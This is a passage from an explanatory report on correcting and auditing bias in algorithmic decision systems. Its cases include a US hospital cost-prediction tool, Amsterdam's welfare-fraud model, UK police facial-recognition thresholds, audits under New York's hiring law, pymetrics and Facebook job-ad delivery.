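One of the best-documented corrections of a biased model changed what the model predicted. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examines a commercial tool that helped US hospitals choose patients for extra care by predicting how much each patient would cost. Hospitals treated a high predicted cost as a sign of serious illness, but Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had poorer access to care. At the score that triggered automatic enrolment, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8.

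The researchers trained new models on the same data with different targets. Black patients made up 14% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted cost, and 27% when it predicted the number of active chronic illnesses. The researchers then worked with the tool's developer on a target that combined cost and health. Among patients with the same score, the combined target reduced the excess illness of Black patients by 84%. The models did not use race as an input, so the correction raised few legal problems.

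The 84% comes from an experiment, not from hospitals using a new version. The new target may also be biased, because people who rarely see a doctor have fewer recorded diagnoses. A hospital that has bought such a tool cannot change the target, but it can ask what the tool predicts and refuse to treat predicted cost as a measure of illness.

### Changing the data

More data helps when a model has seen too few examples from a group. When past decisions were prejudiced, a provider can instead give some records more weight in training than others. A common formula is

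weight = (share of records from the group × share with the label) ÷ share with both

Suppose a benefits office has 1,000 past cases, 500 from each of two groups, and officials marked 200 cases from group A and 300 from group B as worth investigating. If marking were unrelated to group, there would be 250 marked cases in each. Marked cases from group A therefore get a weight of 250 ÷ 200, or 1.25, and those from group B get 250 ÷ 300, or 0.83. The weights are reversed for unmarked cases. The model then learns from data in which officials appear to have marked half of each group.

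This is a good correction if officials suspected group B without reason. But if applications from group B did contain more mistakes, perhaps because the form was available in only one language, the weights erase a real difference and the model will make more errors. The office cannot tell from the records alone which is true. It would have to re-examine a sample of old cases without knowing the applicants' groups.

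### Changing the model

A provider can also remove a proxy from the model's inputs. In 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general reached a $2.5 million settlement with the student lender Earnest, whose model had used the average loan default rate at each applicant's college. The attorney general alleged that this disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. Dropping such an input has little effect if it adds little to the prediction, but if it adds a lot, the lender has to decide how many extra bad loans it will accept.

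A fairness constraint works during training. The program looks for the model with the fewest errors among those that keep the gap between groups below a limit, for example

|TPR for men − TPR for women| ≤ 0.02

where TPR is the true positive rate, the share of qualified people whom the model selects. The constrained model will usually match the training labels a little less well. If those labels are prejudiced, matching them less well may be an improvement.

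A provider can often reduce bias without losing accuracy, because many different models predict about equally well and some have smaller gaps between groups. US lawyers call such a model a less discriminatory alternative. The provider of the supermarket chain's CV-ranking tool could look for one by training 200 versions with different inputs and settings, discarding those that miss too many qualified applicants, and picking the one with the smallest gap in selection rates. It then has to test that version on new applicants, because the smallest of 200 gaps will be partly due to chance. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2025) conclude in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* that purely numerical definitions of such an alternative do not work without this separate data, and that courts will need a standard of reasonableness.

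Under both US and EU law, an employer that could have used a less discriminatory alternative may lose a discrimination case, but neither law sets how much accuracy an organisation must give up. The US lender Upstart agreed to let the law firm Relman Colfax monitor its model for fair lending. The monitoring ended in 2024 without agreement on whether Upstart should adopt a less discriminatory alternative that might be slightly less accurate.

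Reducing bias may lower accuracy less than organisations fear. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2021) examined decisions about scarce public resources in education, mental health, criminal justice and housing safety. They made the models reach people in need equally well across groups with a negligible loss of accuracy, but they did so by choosing a different cut-off for each group, a method that many organisations may not use.

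### When a correction may take account of a person's group

Legal risk is lowest when an organisation measures results by group and uses them to choose between models, provided it obeys the data protection rules, and highest when it makes decisions about an individual based on their group.

In the United States, Title VII bars employers from using different cut-offs by race or sex. Public bodies face a similar obstacle in the Constitution, because courts rarely accept racial classifications by government. White and male workers can also sue, and the Supreme Court confirmed in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025) that members of a majority group need no stronger evidence than others.

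The EU Court of Justice allows some positive action but restricts automatic preferences. In *Kalanke* (1995) it rejected a rule that gave equally qualified women automatic priority for promotion. In *Marschall* (1997) it accepted a similar rule because a man could still get the post on his merits. In *Abrahamsson* (2000) it rejected a rule that preferred a less qualified candidate of the under-represented sex. A hiring tool with a lower cut-off for women would probably be unlawful because it would automatically advance women with lower scores.

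Reweighting and fairness constraints fall between these extremes. The developer uses group data in training, but the finished model applies the same formula to everyone without receiving data on who belongs to which group. Article 4a of the EU's AI Act supports this approach by permitting the use of sensitive data to correct bias as well as to detect it, but equality law still applies. In the United States, a rejected applicant could argue that the developer designed the model to change the racial balance of its results. Courts have not settled whether that argument succeeds.

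Disability is an exception because both EU and US law require employers to make reasonable adjustments for disabled applicants. An employer must often treat a deaf applicant differently, for instance by adding captions to a video interview.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried harder than most organisations to correct a biased model. The city built Smart Check to flag welfare applications for investigation, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. An investigator could then demand an applicant's bank statements or visit their home. The city wanted fewer investigations, a larger share of them justified, and less bias than its caseworkers showed. The model learned from past investigations and used 15 pieces of information, none of which stated an applicant's gender or ethnic background.

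The first version was biased against people with a migration background. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures:

| Original model | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged for investigation | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

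Three of the four measures put non-Dutch applicants at a disadvantage, while the last favours them. The city chose to equalise the second measure, wrong flags as a share of all applicants, to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. But the figures imply that 47% of the Dutch and 60% of the non-Dutch applicants needed investigation, so if the city had reduced wrong flags to 13.7% of all non-Dutch applicants, it would still have flagged 34% of those who had done nothing wrong, against 26% of their Dutch counterparts. The difference between 47% and 60% is also uncertain, because it depends on the judgement of city staff, and the city admitted that the labels were subjective.

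To correct the bias, the city reweighted its training data by Western and non-Western nationality. Before the change, the model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag a non-Western applicant as a Western one. Afterwards, the rates were almost equal. The city wrote in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register that the model treated groups more equally than existing practice did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

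But the correction made the model worse for some people. The model already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than people without children, and reweighting increased the difference. The city had tried to correct only the bias by nationality. Reweighting changes how much each record influences the model, so it can affect any group whose members are unevenly spread between the records that gain weight and those that lose it.

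From June to August 2023, the city used the corrected model on all incoming applications. The nationality bias reversed, and the model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. It was also 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. Investigations mostly increased, and the share that found something barely changed. The city ended the project in November 2023. It had followed emerging best practice and spent a great deal of time and money, according to an account carried by the Pulitzer Center.

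The training data explain part of the failure. City staff had marked more than half of the training cases as worth investigating, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of recipients. A model trained on such data will flag too many people unless someone raises the cut-off. Lighthouse Reports considers that problem easy to solve but finds the reversal of the bias harder to explain. Chance may have contributed to the reversal, since three months is a short period. The city also could not reproduce its original split between training and test data, and Friedler and colleagues (2019) found that the results of fairness corrections can change noticeably with that split. A gain on a single test set may therefore be a poor guide to how the model will treat next year's applicants.

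Withdrawing the model returned applicants to the old process, which was also biased. When the city compared the two, it found that caseworkers were wrongly investigating women more often than men.

### Equality that helps nobody

A correction can close a gap between groups without improving anyone's treatment. Suppose a model detects 90% of melanomas on lighter skin and 75% on darker skin. If a hospital ignores one in six of the model's correct alarms for patients with lighter skin, it will detect 75% in both groups. More patients with lighter skin will then have an undetected cancer, and patients with darker skin will be no better off.

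A correction can narrow the gap between groups by making the model less accurate for every group, which researchers call levelling down. No hospital would do this deliberately, but it may be the easiest way to close a gap when training a model. Zietlow and colleagues (2022) tested fairness methods on image recognition and found that many of them levelled down. A tester can detect the problem by reporting each group's results before and after a correction, instead of the gap alone.

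Levelling down is sometimes justified. When the outcome is a burden, such as a needless investigation, reducing it for the worst-affected group helps that group directly. If a tool gives members of one group jobs because of prejudice, a fair correction has to take that advantage away.

### The cut-off that UK police raised and lowered again

Changing a cut-off takes little time or money, as a case from the United Kingdom shows. Police there use software from the German company Cognitec to compare images of unknown suspects with about 19 million custody photographs. The software gives each pair of faces a similarity score and returns only those above a cut-off. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes a test of this software that searched images of 401 volunteers against roughly 180,000 photographs.

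| Cut-off | Finds the right person, if in the database | Returns a wrong person, if not: everyone | White women | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 14.9% | 71.6% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 3.2% | 38.5% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.1% | 9.9% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

In the test, raising the cut-off from 0.80 to 0.85 would remove more than nine in ten wrong matches and lose fewer than two in a hundred correct ones. Raising it to 0.90 would remove all the wrong matches, but the share of correct matches would then differ by race, with the software finding 98% of Asian, 91% of white and 87% of Black people who are in the database.

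Police chiefs learned in September 2024 that their facial recognition technology was biased, according to Wilding and Boffey in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. The National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC) then raised the cut-off for a possible match, which greatly reduced the bias. It reversed the change the following month, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. Under the stricter setting, the share of searches that produced a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%.

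The fall from 56% to 14% is far larger than the laboratory results would suggest. The volunteers' photographs were in focus and showed the whole face, whereas police often search with security camera images, which can produce lower scores even for the right person. Some of the lost matches would also have been wrong, but Wilding and Boffey do not report how many. Without that number, nobody can tell how many more crimes went unsolved because of the stricter cut-off. The police could have found out by following up a sample of the matches that scored between the two cut-offs.

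The Home Office and the NPCC refused to say which cut-off police now use. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) reports a correct-match rate above 99% at the police cut-off. In the laboratory's test, only cut-offs of about 0.80 or lower came close to that rate, so the police cut-off is probably in the range where the bias is largest.

The laboratory also estimated whom the errors would affect if the people police searched for had the same demographic mix as the people they arrest. At a cut-off of 0.70, Black women would account for 9% of the wrong top matches, although they make up about 1% of arrests. White men would account for 29%, because police search for so many of them. The real figures may differ, since the police database is about a hundred times larger than the test database and has a different demographic mix.

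### Do people correct biased results?

According to *The rise of facial recognition policing* (Wilding, 2026), police forces argued that the bias posed little risk because officers make the final decision. The Home Office similarly said that a trained user and an investigating officer look at every possible match. But the National Physical Laboratory had tested only the software and explicitly left out whether officers correct its bias.

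At least some wrong matches get past the officers. In January 2026, police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer in Southampton, and held him for almost ten hours over a burglary in Milton Keynes, a town he had never visited. The software had matched him with another man of South Asian heritage. Thames Valley Police said its officers had compared the images themselves and thought he was the suspect (Wilding and Booth, *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary*). South Wales Police paid damages to a Black man it had arrested after he came 32nd on a list of possible matches.

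A police inspectorate examined the safeguard in 2026. It found that some investigators did not know that a match is only a lead, and that some checked too little before acting on one, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises a Guardian article. In a few cases, officers relied so heavily on matches that they took inappropriate action. The inspectors also found that the software still wrongly flagged people from ethnic minorities more often.

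Experiments suggest the problem extends beyond the police. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues asked 528 people to choose between job candidates with simulated AI recommendations. Without recommendations, or with unbiased ones, participants chose candidates of different races equally often. When the recommendations favoured one race, participants favoured it too, in up to 90% of cases. In an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy made hiring and lending decisions. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as a fair one.

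People can reduce an algorithm's disparities in some conditions. Cheng and colleagues (2022) studied staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. Following the algorithm alone would have produced a 20-percentage-point gap in investigation rates between Black and white children. The staff's decisions reduced the gap to 9 points. They had long experience of such cases and knew facts from the calls that the algorithm did not use. An officer comparing two faces has no extra information unless they look for it, for example by checking where the person was at the time. Choudhury offered evidence of work meetings in Southampton, but only after his arrest.

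Human review can reduce the harm a biased system does, but even competent reviewers correct the bias only if they catch a larger share of the errors that affect the disadvantaged group. Suppose a system wrongly flags 100 people from one group and 200 from another group of the same size. If reviewers catch half of the errors in each group, 50 and 100 remain, so the second group still suffers twice as many. To equalise the numbers, they would have to catch three-quarters of the errors in the second group while still catching half in the first. Ferrara recommends that systems abstain when they are uncertain, which would let reviewers spend more time on doubtful cases. The deployer would have to check that the system does not abstain mainly for one group, because that group's members would then wait longer for a decision.

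### Who has to act on the result

Several organisations shared responsibility for the police software. In a minister's answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Police* (2025), the Home Office called itself the provider and the police forces the users. It had commissioned the test so that forces could assure themselves that they were meeting their legal duty to consider equality. The NPCC set the cut-off, and forces that got fewer leads as a result persuaded the NPCC to lower the cut-off again. The people most likely to suffer from a wrong match had no part in the decision and did not know about it.

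Outside bodies could not step in because they did not know about the bias either. According to another answer, in Parallel Parliament's *Police* (2026), the Home Office received the first findings in March 2024 and its ministers learned of the bias that October. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, did not learn of it until late November 2025. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), its deputy commissioner called this disappointing, given the ICO's regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

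No rule specified how large a gap between groups had to be before anyone was obliged to act. The laboratory treats a system as equitable if differences between groups are absent, too small to be statistically significant, or of no consequence to the people affected. An organisation can therefore argue that human review makes almost any difference inconsequential. Thames Valley Police admitted that biased software might have contributed to Choudhury's arrest, but an officer saw no need to raise the case for wider learning because a review of the technology was already under way.

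Customers also have to want a correction, and the provider that told FRA its customers showed little interest in fundamental rights had little reason to offer one. The police cases suggest that customers may not take a correction even when the vendor already sells one. British police kept using an old version of Cognitec's software while newer versions had smaller gaps, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. Information Age's *NSW Police switch off Cognitec facial recognition* reports that New South Wales Police had bought no updates since 2011 by the time it switched off its Cognitec search in February 2025. The force did not explain the decision to switch it off, which followed criticism of the software's bias and an audit that warned about the risks.

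### Missing knowledge, missing incentives or real trade-offs?

Some bias goes unfixed because organisations do not know about it. Hospitals used a cost prediction for years before researchers compared it with patients' actual health, and the developer helped to find a correction once it understood the problem. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable groups too often, and the French benefits agency CNAF said that it had never audited its model for bias. Lack of knowledge does not explain why an organisation failed to look for bias in the first place.

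Incentives explain the British case better than lack of knowledge does. Police chiefs knew about the bias, had a measure that reduced it and saw the measure work. They gave it up because it lost them leads, while wrong matches mainly harmed strangers. They would probably have had a stronger incentive to keep the measure if they had had to publish the results at once or justify lowering the cut-off to the regulator.

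Amsterdam had the knowledge and the will to fix its model's bias, but still failed. Its experience is the best evidence that real trade-offs and unstable corrections can prevent a conscientious organisation from succeeding, but it does not show that correction is usually impossible. The city corrected one bias with one method, trained the model on unrepresentative cases and probably set the cut-off too low. A different design might have worked better, or the task might have been unsuitable for prediction because staff could not agree on which applications deserved investigation.

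Organisations that lack an incentive to fix bias also have a reason to call the problem a trade-off, because being unable to fix it looks better than being unwilling to. One way to tell whether the trade-off is real is to check whether the organisation has measured what it would lose by correcting the bias. Amsterdam compared errors by group and published its code, whereas the police counted lost leads, with no published count of how many were correct.

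Trade-offs can also shrink as technology improves. The Home Office has bought a new face-search algorithm which, according to its tests, police can use at settings without significant differences between groups. With such software, a force has less need to trade leads for equal treatment. But the inspectors found bias in the system in November 2026, more than two and a half years after the Home Office received the first results. That month, the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) announced an independent watchdog for police technology.

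## Do outside audits find what internal tests miss?

Outsiders have found serious bias that internal tests missed. An organisation that tests its own system decides which groups to compare, which data to use and who sees the results, and outsiders may make those choices differently. But they have usually found such bias only when they had detailed data on real decisions or could run their own experiments, and many paid audits involve neither.

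| Who examines the system | What they can usually see | What they usually miss | Who chooses the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid auditor | Data and documents the client supplies | Anything the client leaves out | The client, or the law that requires the audit |
| Journalist, campaigner or researcher | Results they can collect or produce themselves | The model and the reasons for its results | The investigator |
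| Regulator or equality body | Documents and explanations it can demand | Systems nobody has complained about | The body itself, within its legal powers |

Access to a system does little to help auditors find bias if they are assessing something else. That may be why two audits of the prison risk tool, which were meant to evaluate its efficiency, found no bias.

### What New York's audits calculate

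New York City's Local Law 144 is the main test of compulsory audits. It was the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software, and employers must publish a summary of the results. It applies to employers and employment agencies that use automated tools for hiring or promotion in the city, including for remote jobs attached to an office there.

The auditor needs a list of applicants with their sex, their race or ethnicity and the tool's result. If the tool accepts or rejects people, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate. If it gives scores, the auditor calculates a "scoring rate", the share of each group that scored above the median for the whole sample. A group's impact ratio, the figure used in the four-fifths rule, is its rate divided by the highest group's rate. There can be up to 23 ratios, covering two sexes, seven racial or ethnic categories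 and their 14 combinations, though the auditor may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data.

The scoring rate is the share of a group that scores above the median, so comparing scoring rates can miss a larger gap at the cut-off that decides who gets an interview. Suppose 52% of group A and 48% of an equally large group B score above the median. The audit would correctly report a ratio of 0.92. But if the employer interviews only the top 10% of applicants, it might invite 13% of group A and 7% of group B, a ratio of 0.54.

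An auditor can calculate all these ratios from a table of results without examining the model. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that the city's rules leave the auditor to decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Employers may also leave out some past data, such as data from a particular period, as long as they disclose this.

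### Employers decide whether the law applies

New York City's AI hiring law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that a tool meets this test under the city's rules if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

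This definition can produce odd results. If the supermarket chain gives a tool's score 40% of the weight and two other criteria 30% each, the law applies. If the other 60% goes to a recruiter's rating instead, the law probably doesn't apply, although the score counts for just as much. Applicants can't know which weights the chain uses.

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) studied how employers responded to the law in its first months. In autumn 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as job seekers would, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers must give applicants. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had published an audit and 12 a notice.

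These figures do not show how many employers broke the law. An employer with no published audit might not use such a tool, might have decided its tool falls outside the definition, or might be ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider cannot tell compliance from violation. Of the 26 employers that answered their questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York.

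Employers also have a reason to keep bad results to themselves, because a rejected applicant could use them in a discrimination case. The fine for failing to publish is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, and a lost lawsuit could cost far more. In a companion study, several auditors said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Auditors also said many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths rule. Yet only nine of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues found in published audits were below the rule's threshold of 0.8. One employer had taken down a report with low ratios for two groups, though it may have stopped using the tool.

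### What the published audits leave out

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published up to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering only about 2% of the 500 largest US companies. New York City keeps no central collection, and some employers replaced the previous year's audit with the new one at the same web address.

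In this larger sample, 53% of the audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This conflicts less with the earlier study than it seems to, because Wright and colleagues collected their 386 ratios from just 13 reports, so a few low ratios could affect a large share of the reports. All the low ratios in the larger sample came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, and none from comparing men with women overall, which supports testing combined groups.

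Three-quarters of the reports used data on real applicants. But the law lets an auditor pool data from several employers that use the same tool, and readers often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit. Some employers seem to have published results from the same analysis. Another 16% of the reports used test data, which the law allows when there are too few real results. In at least one of these, the auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random number function. Random scores are about the same on average for every group, so the audit revealed nothing about the tool.

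The most common problem was missing information about applicants. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown, and in several audits the unknown applicants far outnumbered the others. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If a group has *a* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and *x* applicants are of unknown race, the group's true selection rate must lie within these limits:

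s ÷ (a + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) ÷ (a + x)

Suppose a tool selected 40% of the applicants known to belong to group B (80 of 200) and 45% of those in the group with the highest selection rate. The audit reports the ratio of these rates, 0.89. If the race of another 100 applicants is unknown, group B's selection rate could be from 27% to 60%. With the other group's rate unchanged, the ratio could be from 0.59 to 1.33.

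On this basis, 70% of the published ratios could really be below 0.8. This assumption is extreme, since it puts all the unknown applicants in the same group. When Gerchick and colleagues assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the share fell to 28%. An auditor could also narrow the range by using the tool's results for the unknown applicants. If the tool selected 45 of the 100, group B's rate must be between 31% and 51%, which gives a ratio between 0.70 and 1.13. The law only requires auditors to publish the number of unknown applicants, so readers can't do this calculation.

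### Enforcement by the city

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mostly by responding to complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called this system ineffective. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's public hotline, 75% of the calls never reached the department, and one caller was told to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law.

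The department reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, in areas such as the auditors' independence, the data and the publication of results. Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 32 names came from lists compiled by researchers at Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union. All 32 had published an audit, so the review could not have caught an employer that had published none.

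The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to handle complaints better and check audits more closely. But it declined to look for violations that no one had complained about, to study why it received so few complaints, or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had found. Without such efforts, the department will rarely hear about employers that wrongly decide the law does not apply to them, because applicants seldom know what software an employer uses.

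The department gave this reply before Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, took over in early 2026. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department now has more money and staff and a new research and analytics division, and that algorithmic decisions are one of its priorities. These changes make enforcement more likely. The department could probably also reduce employers' discretion without a new law, because it wrote the rules on how much weight a tool must carry to be covered.

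### How a tool can pass an audit and still disadvantage applicants

The clearest case of outsiders finding what internal tests had missed concerns pymetrics, whose software recommends job applicants based on how they play online games. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers from 2018 to 2022. The games measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees from random people in its database. The model scores each applicant, and pymetrics does not recommend those who score below 0.5.

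The company tried to remove bias from every model, and its own researchers had found no gap large enough to raise concern under US guidelines. The new study confirmed their result for all positions combined, with the software recommending 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90.

The result changed when the researchers examined each position separately. About 11% of the positions with enough data had an adverse impact on Black applicants, meaning a ratio below 0.8 and a gap too large to plausibly be chance, even after correcting for the number of positions tested. These positions received 26% of all applications from Black people. For Asian applicants, the figures were 5% of positions and 15% of applications. If the software had recommended Black and Asian applicants for these positions at the same rate as the most successful group, about 41,000 more of their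 applications would have passed.

Pooling can hide a gap in two ways. Gaps in opposite directions can cancel out, as in this invented example:

| | Group A selected | Group B selected | Lower rate ÷ higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse jobs | 200 of 500 (40%) | 300 of 500 (60%) | 0.67 |
| Finance jobs | 300 of 500 (60%) | 200 of 500 (40%) | 0.67 |
| All jobs | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 1.00 |

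Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, used a similar example of warehouse and finance jobs in Dunham (2026), *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*. But pooling jobs can also hide a gap that no opposite gap offsets. Imagine ten jobs that each attract the same number of applicants. Nine have a selection rate of 60% for both groups, and the tenth has a rate of 60% for group A but only 30% for group B. The pooled rates are 60% and 57%, a ratio of 0.95. This dilution probably explains more of the pymetrics result than cancelling out does, because only 0.5% of positions had an adverse impact on white applicants.

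An audit under Local Law 144 could easily miss such gaps. Bommasani and colleagues note that the city's example of the calculation appears to merge data from different jobs and even different employers. They recommend that auditors assess each job separately, in line with US employment guidelines. But many jobs attract too few applicants for a reliable test. Even in this large dataset, only 772 of the 1,746 positions had enough data on Black applicants.

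Frida Polli, a co-author of the company's earlier analysis, defended pooling in 2023, telling Bloomberg Government that auditing vendors makes sense because a change to an algorithm affects all of a vendor's clients. This is a good reason to audit the vendor, but it doesn't justify publishing only an average, since pymetrics trained different models for different jobs.

The study also found a harm that no single employer could have seen. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% were rejected for all ten, which is more than would be expected if the decisions were independent. Some employers shared a model, so an applicant received the same score from each. Separate models also reused the results of the same games for 330 days. The researchers found no such excess in an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. They could not tell whether the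 people who were always rejected would have done the jobs well.

The findings are also limited to one vendor and an unusual kind of test, and only about 40% of applicants had stated their race. The researchers do not know why the bias occurred, according to Stanford University (2026). They also could not establish that any employer had broken the law.

Access was only part of why Bommasani and colleagues succeeded. They also had results for real applicants, and their agreement with pymetrics gave the company no power to edit or veto their work. In an earlier study that pymetrics paid for, outside researchers inspected seven of its models and confirmed that the company's training method constrained them to avoid adverse impact. A model can satisfy that constraint during training and still treat real applicants unequally, because the applicants may differ from the people in the training data.

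### Testing Facebook by buying advertisements

Global Witness tested how Facebook delivers job advertisements without access to its algorithm or to data on individual users. It bought advertisements linked to real vacancies and let Facebook choose who would see them, without asking it to favour either sex. It then used the audience figures that Facebook gives advertisers. *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means* (Napolitano, 2026) reports that in France, Facebook showed the preschool teacher advertisements to women 93% of the time and the mechanic advertisements to women 6% of the time.

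The test is convincing because it compared two jobs. If women used Facebook more than men, both advertisements would have reached mostly women. But the experiment could not show why the audiences differed. Facebook may have predicted that men would click on one advertisement and women on the other, or other advertisers may have outbid Global Witness to reach one sex.

Discrimination law helped make up for the missing access by shifting the burden of proof to Meta. The Dutch equality body ruled against the company in February 2025, and the French rights watchdog did the same that October. Neither decision is legally binding, so both bodies depend on persuasion, publicity or later court action to bring about change.

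Meta told the French watchdog that its algorithms simply aim to reach the people most interested in an advertisement, and compared itself to a sports brand that advertises in a sports magazine rather than a gardening one. Advertisers have a legitimate interest in not paying to reach people who will ignore them. But a woman on Facebook cannot know which job advertisements she isn't seeing, whereas anyone can pick up a sports magazine. Predicted interest also partly reflects who does each job now, so relying on it can help to keep women out of jobs in garages and men out of jobs in preschools.

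Under a 2022 settlement with the US Justice Department over housing advertisements, Meta also built a less discriminatory delivery system. It compares the people who see an advertisement with those who were eligible to see it, and adjusts delivery to reduce differences by sex and estimated race. Meta later extended the system to job advertisements in the United States. An outside reviewer checked whether Meta met numerical targets for housing advertisements. This is much stricter than New York's arrangement, which lets an employer publish any ratio.

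### What regulators can add

In the Dutch student-grant case, journalists, the national statistics office and a regulator each contributed something different. In 2023, journalists reported that nearly all the students whom lawyers were defending against grant-fraud accusations had a migration background. Lawyers' clients are not a representative sample, so this was grounds for suspicion but not proof. Statistics Netherlands later supplied figures that confirmed the suspicion.

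The Dutch data protection authority then examined whether the student-grant agency had a good reason for its selection rules, a question no bias metric could have settled. In November 2024 it found the agency's approach discriminatory and illegal, because the agency had no objective justification for the factors it used to score students. By then, the agency had used the method for about ten years and had checked thousands of students.

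Regulators often start late because somebody has to alert them. The EEOC filed its first lawsuit over hiring software in 2022, against iTutorGroup, a company that hired English tutors. Its software automatically rejected older applicants. The case began with an applicant who had applied twice with different birth dates and received an interview offer only when she appeared younger. The company settled in 2023 for $365,000. Her test worked because the software rejected older applicants outright. If it had only lowered their scores a little, two applications from one person would probably have revealed nothing.

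### Who pays the auditor

Local Law 144 bars auditors who have a financial stake in the employer or the vendor, but the employer or vendor still chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor who reports bad results may lose the client to a more lenient rival. Gerchick and colleagues found one auditor that declared whether tools had "passed" even when the race or sex of most applicants was unknown. They found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool, though it may have failed some whose owners kept the report private.

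Clients can also exaggerate what an audit found. Critics accused HireVue, a large vendor of video interview software, of "audit-washing" by misrepresenting a 2021 audit of its products, according to Bloomberg Government.

Evidence from another field suggests that changing who pays auditors would help. Duflo and colleagues (2013) ran an experiment with environmental auditors of factories in Gujarat, India. Normally, each factory chose and paid its auditor. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories also reduced their pollution. Bias is harder to recheck than pollution because the auditor must make more choices about groups and data, but a second analyst could repeat the calculation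 if the auditor kept the original records.

Investigators who take no money from the organisation avoid this conflict, though they may have others. Campaigners need striking results to attract attention and may not publicise a test that finds nothing. Readers can judge a test more easily if its method is published in enough detail for others to repeat it. Global Witness's result is unlikely to be a fluke, because researchers found similar patterns in Facebook's advertising in Germany, Switzerland and the United States.

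Money and labor also determine who carries out each kind of scrutiny. A vendor can spread the cost of one audit over all its customers, which is the main practical argument for pooling. Buying a few advertisements is cheap, but six researchers spent more than a year searching for New York's audits.

### The case for self-assessment

Speed is the best argument for letting organisations test their own systems. A provider can test a model before anyone uses it and again after every update, while most outside investigations begin after people have been harmed. An annual audit can also be out of date. Some of New York's 2024 audits appeared to use data from the same period as the 2023 ones.

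Developers also know things about their models that outsiders do not, so they can find out which input causes a gap, and train and compare alternative models. Bommasani and colleagues had millions of results but could not say whether pymetrics could have built a less discriminatory model, because they had not seen how the company developed its models.

Confidentiality can also be a legitimate reason to test internally. An outside auditor may need applicants' ethnicity or health data, which Article 4a of the AI Act does not let an organisation pass to other parties. Staff may also look harder for problems if a bad result will not immediately become evidence against their employer. The unpublished audits in New York suggest that employers do fear this. But if results always remain private, applicants cannot tell whether an organisation is correcting its bias or hiding it.

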